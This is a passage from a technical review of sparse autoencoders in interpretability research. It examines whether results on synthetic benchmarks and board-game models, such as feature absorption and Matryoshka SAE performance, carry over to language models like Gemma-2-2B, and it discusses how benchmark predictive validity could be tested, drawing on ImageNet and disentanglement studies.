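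The method that did better on loss recovered in chess therefore also did better on it in Gemma. The methods appeared tied on coverage, but SAEBench has no direct equivalent to check that against. Absorption is related, since both metrics depend on whether a latent fires on all cases of its concept, but it covers only first letters. In both settings, which method did better depended on the metric. Only loss recovered could be compared like for like, and there was a 50% chance that a random guess would have matched the Gemma result.

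The results for width transferred less well from the games to Gemma. On the games, SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage and board reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096. On Gemma, extra width worsened absorption for every design and SCR for most. Relative size is unlikely to explain the conflict, since the game SAEs had 8 or 16 latents per activation dimension and Gemma's two larger widths had about 7 and 28. The difference in metrics is a more likely cause. Coverage can improve with width because there are more latents to choose from, but the extra latents also include specific ones that can activate in place of a general one, which the absorption metric penalizes. Concluding from chess that wider SAEs separate concepts better would have been wrong for most designs on Gemma.

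### Why absorption makes an SAE sparser

Suppose a parent concept is present on 40% of inputs and its child on 10%, always with the parent. Their directions $p$ and $c$ are at right angles, and each has strength 1. An SAE can give each concept its own latent, or learn one latent for "parent without child" and another that points along $p + c$.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 40% of inputs | 30% of inputs |
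| Child latent fires on | 10% of inputs | 10% of inputs |
| Active latents per input | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average L1 penalty, with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Parent cases that the parent latent misses | none | a quarter |

An ordinary encoder can produce the second arrangement by computing the parent latent as $p - c$, which is 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both are. Both arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly, so any pressure towards fewer active latents favours absorption. The parent latent still has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86.

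Researchers have studied absorption in language models mainly through spelling, where the parent feature might be "starts with S" and the child feature the word "short". Chanin and colleagues introduced absorption in *A is for Absorption*, which first appeared in September 2024. The published version contains both a small synthetic experiment and the spelling results. The two agree in direction, but the publication record doesn't establish which the researchers saw first, so absorption isn't a documented case of toy data predicting a failure.

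Absorption in real SAEs is also messier than in the example. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a "starts with S" latent might fire on 95% of the right tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%. When they inspected SAEs by hand, they found that the main latent often still fires weakly and that several other latents can together represent the rest of the feature. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption took one or both of these forms. The original metric missed some of these patterns, so they developed a version that measures partial absorption. The original metric also checked whether removing the absorbing latents affected the model's spelling. This check works only in early and middle layers, because the model later moves the information to another token.

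The arithmetic explains why absorption happens, but it doesn't reliably predict which designs absorb most. In the example, absorption lowers an L1 penalty by 12%. At the end of p-annealing, when the penalty is the sum of activations raised to the power 0.2, absorption lowers it by 19%. P-annealed SAEs should therefore absorb more than ReLU SAEs, but on Gemma they absorbed less than both ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, which also use an L1 penalty. Other parts of training evidently matter too. For instance, in the December 2024 version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs with many dead latents absorbed less than the newer designs.

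### Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda described Matryoshka SAEs in an online post in December 2024, three months after the absorption paper, and a longer paper followed in 2025. Apart from an extra term to revive dead latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left(\|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

where $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty.

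The example above shows how this discourages absorption. Let the smaller subset contain only the parent latent and the larger subset contain both latents, and let the penalty count active latents. With separate latents, the smaller subset leaves the child unexplained on 10% of inputs, for an average error of 0.1. With absorption, it leaves both concepts unexplained on those inputs, for an error of 0.2. The totals are:

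$$\text{separate: } 0.1 + 0.9\lambda, \qquad \text{absorbed: } 0.2 + 0.7\lambda$$

Separate latents give a lower total loss than absorption when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, the totals would be $0.5\lambda$ for separate latents and $0.4\lambda$ for absorption, so absorption would give the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench use BatchTopK, which has a fixed budget of active latents instead of a penalty. A similar tradeoff applies to them, because absorption worsens the reconstruction from the smaller subset but frees a latent for use elsewhere.

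The remedy has a drawback, because the single latent that leaves the smallest error tilts about 17 degrees from the parent's direction towards the child's. Its error is 0.07, compared with 0.1 for a latent that points exactly along the parent's direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this kind of mixing "hedging" and expect it whenever an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features. The smallest subset of a Matryoshka SAE is designed to have fewer latents than features.

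Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption on Gemma. This is the closest case here to a successful forecast, because a known cause implied that a particular kind of change should help, and it did. However, the spelling results were already public when the design appeared, so the success can't be credited to toy data alone. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Karvonen and Nanda worked on both the Matryoshka paper and SAEBench, and Chanin helped build SAEBench's absorption metric.

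### Five known findings in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to real language models because the benchmark reproduces five findings:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench.
- SAEs detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
- Activating more latents raises recall and lowers precision.
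- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally.

The paper cites earlier work for all five results, so the benchmark did not predict any of them in advance. It also acknowledges that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the amount of hierarchy or the degree of overlap, so a benchmark designer has considerable freedom. However, Matryoshka's lead on latent quality and Matching Pursuit's lead on reconstruction survived most changes to the settings, so neither result depended on a precise choice. The match with earlier work shows that the benchmark is consistent with what researchers already knew, which a dataset of ten unrelated features might not be.

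Some of the findings are easier to reproduce than others. Almost any detector trades precision for recall, so all but unusual benchmarks should show precision falling and recall rising as L0 increases. For example, suppose a feature is present on 5% of inputs and a latent fires on 4%, always correctly, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. If a higher L0 makes the latent fire on 6% of inputs, including 4.8% where the feature is present, precision falls to 0.8 and recall rises to 0.96.

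The gap between SAEs and probes is more informative, but the comparison was uneven. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each probe its own threshold, chosen from 499 candidates to maximize F1, whereas an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. This difference may explain part of the gap between the SAEs' F1 score of 0.88 and the probes' 0.974. The language-model comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues also differed because it trained classifiers on 16 or 128 latents. When Chanin's later audit trained classifiers on several latents in SynthSAEBench, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features within its range. The benchmark therefore reproduces the weakness of individual latents better than the weakness of classifiers trained on several latents.

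The near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU depends on how they are trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings to work better on the synthetic data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran both designs on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With 100 active latents, it was 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

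Matryoshka SAEs' high scores are also partly due to how they were trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the method for reviving dead latents to use a separate loss for each nested subset. Matryoshka SAEs trained with the standard method did worse, especially at low L0. This could be one reason Korznikov's team ranked Matryoshka SAEs last on the same data.

The synthetic-data and language-model results for Matching Pursuit SAEs come from overlapping researchers. SAEBench's main comparison didn't include this design, and the evidence of its poor scores comes from an online post that Chanin wrote in 2025. But the explanation for those scores is new. On synthetic data, Matching Pursuit SAEs improved their reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions. If the same thing happens in language models, the reconstruction advantage of Matching Pursuit SAEs should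 shrink in models with more dimensions, other things being equal. Unlike the five findings, this prediction came first from synthetic data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test it on language models.

### TopK's lead on independent features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data and then on language models. On synthetic data with no hierarchy, TopK SAEs recovered far more features than the other three designs. When all features were equally common, those three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE.

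When the researchers varied how often features fired, from about once in 300,000 inputs to 6% of inputs, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They found no sign of a similar advantage on Gemma-2-2B. TopK SAEs with partly random weights remained competitive with fully trained ones, and the same was true of the other designs. They conclude that TopK's lead was an artefact of the synthetic setup.

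This check is indirect, because nobody can count the true features that a TopK SAE recovers from Gemma, but SAEBench is consistent with its result. At low L0, TopK ranked just behind BatchTopK on reconstruction, and the newer designs other than Matryoshka were often hard to tell apart. The synthetic test strongly favored TopK over BatchTopK, but on Gemma the choice made little difference.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

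Training an SAE on a network with random weights shows how well it can score when the network has learned nothing. On chess, board reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.01 under this control. Results on language models are more mixed. Heap and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that SAEs find features even in transformers with random weights.

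Karvonen and colleagues followed this up by training TopK SAEs on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B and on the trained model. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, while those on the random model did about as well as individual activation entries or worse. But automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Karvonen's team notes that it and Heap's team used different scoring methods, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

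TPP scores were higher on the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP between models, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. The caution is reasonable, but accuracy that starts lower can't fall as far, so the lower start doesn't obviously explain the higher scores.

Chess probably gave such a clear result because of the type of concept tested. A network has to work out a board position from the whole list of moves, which a random network doesn't do. The topic of a news article, however, is often obvious from a few words, and even a random network passes on information about which words it received. This problem also appeared to a small extent in chess, where the SAE on the random network did almost as well as the one on the trained network at detecting whether a player still had a queen. The collapse on chess is therefore a good guide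 only to language tasks in which the model has to compute something that isn't evident from individual words.

### SAEs with partly random weights

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and instead restricted what the SAE could learn, using three baselines. The first had a fixed random decoder, so the SAE learned when each latent fired and how strongly, but not its direction. The second had a fixed random encoder and learned its thresholds and decoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

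The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Each baseline uses the starting values the researchers chose for their main comparison.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
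| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and RAVEL, but no single baseline does so on every metric. The random decoder comes close on probing with one latent but is far behind on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. They say that roughly a quarter of these comparisons showed no significant difference, but their own counts give 19 of 60, or almost a third. With only three runs per SAE, the tests could have missed real differences in some of those 19.

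The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. The researchers calculate that the chance that any decoder direction can exactly reach a given feature is less than one in $10^{315}$. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot about a feature, and the SAE's encoder is free to learn when the feature occurs.

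A stricter limit strengthens this result. Each decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its random start, so its similarity with a feature at right angles to that start could be at most about 0.31. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. These two metrics therefore don't require accurate decoder directions.

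On Llama, near-ties on RAVEL between baselines and trained SAEs are weak evidence, because the metric barely separates a broken SAE from a good one. One baseline failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and chance-level probing accuracy (0.5), but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

### Why a fully random SAE did worse

Chanin's audit compared an intact SAE with a random one that had no trained weights, and the random SAE scored far lower on every metric. This seems to contradict the results above, but each of Korznikov's baselines still trained a substantial part of the SAE to reconstruct activations.

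Chanin's random SAE scored 0.291 on RAVEL and Korznikov's random encoder scored 0.64, probably because they differ in how well they reconstruct activations. SAEBench's version of RAVEL puts the SAE's reconstruction into the model without adding back the error. An SAE that cannot reconstruct activations therefore destroys the facts that the test is supposed to edit, while a random encoder with a trained decoder can preserve many of them.

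The two studies' probing results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Probing depends on when latents fire, so the random encoder is the closest match to Chanin's control. With five latents, the random encoder scored 0.12 below the fully trained SAE, and Chanin's random SAE scored 0.11 below the intact one. The studies used different SAEs and Chanin used fewer probing datasets, so the similarity of these gaps is partly luck, but random firing patterns clearly lowered probing scores in both.

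Automated interpretability scores fit the same pattern. Korznikov's soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, close to the trained SAE's 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 on that test, and only about 30% of the random encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.694 on a test where always answering "no" gives about 0.71. On several metrics, an SAE can score well with nearly random decoder directions, but it scores much worse when its latents fire at random.

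### Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia and Gemma

Results for sparse autoencoders can differ between language models, and when they do, a controlled test can't match all of them. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka had a clear advantage on SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Patterns on TPP, sparse probing and absorption also differed substantially between the two models, although trends in reconstruction were similar.

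They suggest that Pythia doesn't represent the tested concepts clearly enough. If gender has no clean representation in Pythia, even a perfect SAE couldn't isolate it in a few latents. But probes do fairly well on these datasets even when the model's weights are random, so much of the information is easy to detect. The explanation must therefore be that Pythia represents the concepts less separably, not that the information is missing.

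Noise could also have obscured a real advantage on Pythia-160M. In Chanin's audit, repeated SCR runs varied far more on GPT-2 small, which is similar in size to Pythia-160M, than on Llama-3.1-8B. SCR may be similarly noisy on Pythia.

The SAEs also differed. Pythia's activations have a third as many dimensions as Gemma's, so an SAE with 65,000 latents has about 85 per dimension on Pythia and 28 on Gemma. Removing 20 latents might therefore remove less of a concept on Pythia if the SAE has split it into many parts. The researchers also used a layer two-thirds of the way through Pythia but slightly before the middle of Gemma, and their tests of public Gemma SAEs showed large differences between layers. Testing several layers and relative widths on both models would help separate these explanations.

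SynthSAEBench uses 768-dimensional activations with an average length chosen to match Pythia-160M's, but its results on whether Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best are closer to those from Gemma than to those from Pythia. Matching the dimension and average length of a model's activations is evidently not enough to reproduce the ranking of SAE designs found on that model.

### Summary of the comparisons

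In the table, "same study" means that the controlled and language-model results appeared together, so their dates don't show which came first.

| Controlled result | Language-model result | Did the direction hold? | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-annealing beats the L1 penalty on board games | It also does so on five metrics on Gemma | Yes | Controlled |
| Gated SAEs beat p-annealing on loss recovered in chess | Gated SAEs also reconstruct better on Gemma | Yes | Controlled |
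| p-annealing matches Gated SAEs on chess coverage | It has less absorption on Gemma | No direct equivalent | Controlled |
| Wider SAEs have better coverage on board games | They have more absorption, and most have lower SCR scores | No | Controlled |
| A hierarchy of concepts causes absorption | Absorption occurs in first-letter spelling | Yes | Same study |
| Nested subsets should reduce absorption | Matryoshka SAEs have less of it on Gemma | Yes | The reasoning, but after the spelling results |
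| SynthSAEBench reproduces five findings | Earlier work had reported all five | Mostly, though two depend on training choices | Language model |
| TopK recovers far more independent features | It shows no similar advantage on Gemma | No | Same study |
| Good reconstruction can hide poor feature recovery | SAEs with nearly random decoders reconstruct Gemma's activations well | Probably, but nobody can measure recovery on Gemma | Same study |
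| Scores collapse on a random chess network | Probing and SCR fall on a random Pythia-1B, but interpretability barely changes and TPP rises | Partly | Controlled |
| Matryoshka SAEs lead on SynthSAEBench | They lead on SCR on Gemma but not on Pythia-160M | On one model of two | Language model |

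## What would show that a test predicts realistic performance

A direct experiment would score several SAE training methods on a controlled test and on realistic tasks, then compare the two rankings. No published study appears to have done this. The evidence so far comes from individual findings that researchers chose to compare, some of which recurred on language models and some of which did not.

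### The direct experiment

*Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, distinguishes two kinds of test validity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and predictive validity if it correlates as expected with other outcomes. If SynthSAEBench and SAEBench ranked methods similarly, that would be convergent validity, because both are meant to measure the quality of an SAE. For predictive validity, a benchmark's scores would have to correlate with an outcome such as success at detecting harmful requests.

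Both are forms of external validity, which means that a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Internal validity means that the result is right within that setting. Chanin cites a review by Liao and colleagues that sorts evaluation failures into these two kinds and counts noise, leaked test data and weak baselines as internal. Repeated runs of SynthSAEBench barely differ, which is one part of internal validity, but a repeatable score can still be irrelevant to language models. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. The direct experiment would test one of those assumptions.

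An SAE trained on synthetic data can't be reused on Gemma-2-2B. Its latents point along invented features, and its inputs have 768 dimensions instead of 2,304. Each setting therefore needs its own SAEs, so only the training method can be scored in both. The method consists of the design, the loss, the training budget, and the rules for choosing width and L0.

Researchers already run experiments of this form on training data. For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained language models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. They then checked how often the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. The small and large models are different networks, so the collection is the unit of comparison.

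For SAEs, the experiment would have four steps:

1. Write down each method in full, including how it sets L0 in a new setting.
2. Train several SAEs per method in each setting, with different random seeds.
3. Average the scores of each method's SAEs, separately for the controlled test and each realistic task.
4. Compare the rankings of the methods.

Existing studies provide only part of this evidence. Chanin's audit compared 35 SAEs on known features and on imitations of three SAEBench metrics, but both sets of scores came from synthetic data. Wang and colleagues compared an interpretability score with steering on 90 SAEs, but that score is a proxy metric rather than a controlled test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite five matching findings to support their claim that SynthSAEBench results transfer.

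The published scores are not enough for a convincing answer. SynthSAEBench reports results for five designs and SAEBench for seven, but only four designs appear in both: ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The two projects also trained these four designs with different settings.

### Spearman correlation and selection regret

The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. If there are no ties, it is

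$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. Here is an invented example with five methods, in which rank 1 is the lowest score:

| Method | Controlled score | Realistic score | Controlled rank | Realistic rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
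| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.76 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.73 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30. A simpler measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of automatically built benchmarks, uses it alongside Spearman correlation. In the example, six of the ten pairs match, compared with five expected from guessing.

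Someone choosing a method cares most about what the choice costs. Selection regret is the performance lost by picking the method with the best controlled score:

$$\text{regret} = \max_i r_i - r_{\text{chosen}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the realistic score of method $i$. Choosing by the controlled test gives E, which scores 0.73, while the best method, D, scores 0.76, for a regret of 0.03. A random choice would score 0.728 on average, for a regret of 0.032, so the controlled test barely helps in choosing a method, despite its positive correlation with the realistic scores.

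The same change in scores can affect regret and correlation very differently. If D and E swapped realistic scores, the correlation would rise only to 0.50, but the regret would fall to zero, because correlation describes the whole ranking and regret depends only on the top choice. This makes regret more relevant to a user but more sensitive to luck in a single experiment.

Neither measure shows whether any of the SAEs are worth using. If a linear probe scored 0.80 on the same task, even a perfect controlled test would pick an SAE that scored 0.04 lower than the probe. The experiment therefore also needs to compare the SAEs with the best method that doesn't use one.

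### Small panels and noisy scores

Four designs can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings have a 1/24 chance of agreeing perfectly. A two-sided test also counts exact reversal, which raises the chance to 2/24, or 0.083. SynthSAEBench and SAEBench share only four designs, so even perfect agreement between their rankings would miss the usual 5% threshold. The table shows the smallest correlation that would meet the threshold.

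| Number of methods | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | none |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |

A correlation of at least 0.30 across five methods, as in the example, would occur by chance about a third of the time. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of language models in European languages, reports rank agreement with four other benchmarks ranging from 0.00 to 0.60, and sensibly calls the values "descriptive rather than significant" because they rest on five models.

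Noise creates a different problem, which is that it makes a good test look worse than it is. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between methods. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the correlation that researchers observe is approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{controlled}} \times R_{\text{realistic}}}$$

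where the two $R$ values are the reliabilities. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed value would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

Reliabilities that low are plausible for SAEs. When Chanin compared four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE, the choice of variant explained only a quarter of the variation in sae-probes with five latents, a reliability of 0.25, even though this was one of the steadiest metrics he tested. If a realistic task were equally noisy, a controlled test that perfectly predicted each variant's average score would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with scores from single training runs. Averaging four independent runs per variant would raise the reliability to 0.57 and the correlation to about 0.76. Extra runs don't replace extra methods, though, because four methods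 can be ranked in only 24 orders, even with ten runs each.

### Mixed panels, L0 and width

Adding obviously worse methods to the panel can make the result look impressive without making the test any better at choosing among the original methods. Suppose five older methods join the five newer ones in the example, and every older method scores below every newer one on both tests. If the correlation is 0.30 within each group, it is 0.83 across all ten, but using the test to choose among the newer methods still loses 0.03.

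Most SAE research compares close variants. In Chanin's audit, the rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones. An experiment on whether a test predicts realistic performance should report results separately for new designs and for small changes to one design, since the test could be useful for only one of them.

The same arithmetic applies if the two groups of five differ in L0 instead of quality. If activating more latents raises both scores, an experiment that mixes SAEs with an L0 of 20 and an L0 of 100 will find a strong correlation even if the controlled test can't rank designs at either level. Differences in width can have the same effect. One remedy is to compute the correlation separately among SAEs with the same L0 and width. Wang and colleagues did a similar analysis of interpretability and steering. They found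 a Kendall's tau of 0.30 overall and about 0.25 after controlling for design, sparsity and language model, so these differences explain only a small part of the agreement.

Matching L0 between settings is hard because about 34 features are active at once in SynthSAEBench, but nobody knows the number in Gemma. An L0 of 25 may be roughly right for SynthSAEBench and far too low for Gemma. Each method therefore needs a rule for setting L0 in advance. If researchers instead try many values and report each method's best result on realistic tasks, some methods will benefit from lucky runs.

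### New tasks and new language models

A correlation on one task is weak evidence about other tasks. Linear probes tied for best at detecting concepts in AxBench and came last at steering, so no single ranking of methods could have predicted both results. In *DataDecide*, the computation needed to predict results with a given accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Using small models to predict results on the question sets MMLU and ARC took much less computation than predicting results on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model completes a description. Results on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, were hard to predict at every model size.

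To show that a controlled test generalises across tasks, researchers would need to develop it on some tasks and check it on others. The held-out tasks should be of a different kind. For a test developed on a dataset of professions, steering or finding a hidden flaw in a dataset would be a much stronger check than another dataset of professions. Any overall average also depends on which tasks are included. Chanin cites work by Dehghani and colleagues showing that different subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, produce substantially different rankings of the same models.

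Researchers also need to check the realistic tasks. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that many benchmark problems persist even when researchers can run the ideal experiment. A task with wrong labels, or one that SAEs and simple baselines both solve almost perfectly, would be a poor target for prediction no matter how many methods the researchers trained.

Showing that a test generalises across language models requires checking it on models from other families and of other sizes. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear lead on one SAEBench metric on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, so a test that predicted the Gemma ranking might have failed on Pythia. Training hundreds of SAEs on one model doesn't show whether the test works on others. Reporting each model separately also helps, because correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and −0.1 on three models average 0.4, which hides the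 test's complete failure on the third.

Researchers should also publish their predictions before they see the realistic results, because a synthetic benchmark has many adjustable settings. If someone tries 20 independent versions with no predictive value and tests each for a positive correlation at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Fixing the benchmark and publishing its predicted ranking in advance would keep researchers from choosing a version after seeing which ones pass, especially if they also stated what result would count as a failure.

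The controlled test should also predict realistic performance better than measures that need less computation, such as reconstruction error on the language model itself. *DataDecide* shows why this comparison is worth making. It tested eight methods that extrapolate from models of several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking the data collections by results at one small size.

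### Does accuracy on ImageNet predict other results?

Computer-vision researchers have run this kind of experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For years they designed networks to classify its images more accurately, assuming that networks that did better on ImageNet would also do better on other tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this assumption on 16 networks and 12 other image datasets. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%.

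| How the network was used on the new dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep the ImageNet-trained network fixed and train a simple classifier on its output | 0.99 |
| Continue training the whole network | 0.96 |
| Train the same design from random weights | 0.55 |

These are ordinary correlations between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets, after a transformation that makes gains near 100% count for more. The last row is the closest match for SAEs, because only the architecture carries over and the weights are trained from scratch. In that row, the correlation was 0.86 for the larger datasets but 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples, and the latter was not statistically significant.

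The high correlations also depended on training every network in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available networks with fixed weights, the correlation was low and not significant. They traced this to four training choices, including label smoothing, which softens the training labels, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Together the four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Different training settings can therefore hide a real relationship, and this could easily happen in an experiment on public SAEs from several teams.

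Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, like ImageNet itself. They tested 19 networks on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. Across the full range of ImageNet accuracy, from 57% to 83%, the trends looked strong. Among networks above 70%, they were much weaker:

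| Task | Correlation | Gain for each extra point on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The melanoma task has the highest correlation with ImageNet, but ten extra points on ImageNet would add only half a point there. They would add almost three points on the protein task, where the correlation is lower. Correlation alone doesn't show how much a better ImageNet score would improve results on another task. With fewer than 19 networks, none of these correlations is significant, so moderate true relationships remain possible.

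Fang and colleagues considered whether the tasks were too easy for better networks to show an advantage. For eye disease, they compared their results with a public competition whose winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors. With higher-resolution images, more varied training images and extra data, two of their networks reached 0.896 and a deeper one reached 0.890. Higher scores were possible, but choosing a network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not produce them. A similar check would matter for SAEs on tasks where a linear probe is already nearly perfect, such as DeepMind's detection of harmful requests.

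The narrower range of accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, since all of Kornblith's networks were also above 70%. Kornblith and colleagues averaged over 12 datasets, which removes some noise, whereas Fang and colleagues report each dataset separately. The source of the images is another likely reason for the difference. Rankings changed least when the new data was most similar to the old. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets built in the style of the original. On one of them, the top 13 networks lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points of accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

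Agreement between SynthSAEBench and SAEBench probably wouldn't be enough to show that SynthSAEBench predicts realistic performance. SAEBench mostly uses datasets that researchers collected for benchmarking, so a controlled test might predict its scores well but predict performance on practical tasks badly.

### Choosing disentanglement methods on simulated images

Research on disentanglement resembles SAE research more closely. Its goal is to train a network, without labels, to describe each image with a few numbers that each track one factor, such as an object's colour, shape or size. As with SAEs, researchers mostly tested their methods on artificial data because they knew its correct factors.

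Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, six settings for each method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. They then chose the method and setting that scored best in one situation and compared it with a randomly chosen model in another. A choice with no predictive value would win about half the time.

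| What changed between choosing and testing | How often the chosen method did at least as well |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 80.7% |
| The metric | 62.6% |
| The dataset | 59.3% |
| The metric and the dataset | 54.9% |

Most of the advantage disappeared when the dataset changed. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on a given dataset. The method and its setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Locatello and colleagues also found that better disentanglement didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples, although this expected benefit was one of the main practical reasons for wanting it.

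In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) obtained better results with real photographs. They built a robotic arm to hold objects in front of three cameras, and they photographed every combination of seven factors, producing more than a million images. They also made two simulated versions of the scene, one realistic and one deliberately simple, and trained 270 models across the three datasets.

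The method and setting that scored best on the realistic simulation beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, compared with 78% for those that scored best on the simple simulation. But models trained on simulated images did badly on photographs, even when their training method was a good choice. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) later found the same contrast. Its new method scored about 0.95 on both simulated images and photographs when trained separately on each, but 0.49 or 0.56 when a model trained on one was moved to the other. The new method beat the older one in all four cases.

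Gondal and colleagues also chose their metrics at random, so their 72% and 78% are most comparable with the 54.9% of Locatello and colleagues. One likely explanation for the difference is that Gondal's simulations contained exactly the same seven factors as the photographs, while most pairs of Locatello's datasets had different factors. Locatello and colleagues found that good settings transferred reliably between only one pair of datasets, which contained the same shapes with and without random colours. Good settings didn't transfer reliably to versions of those shapes with noisy or painted backgrounds, so shared factors weren't always enough. Visual realism mattered little in Gondal's study, where the simple simulation worked at least as well as the realistic one. The six-point difference between them may be due to chance, because the study used only three random seeds per setting.

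### Where the comparison with SAEs fails

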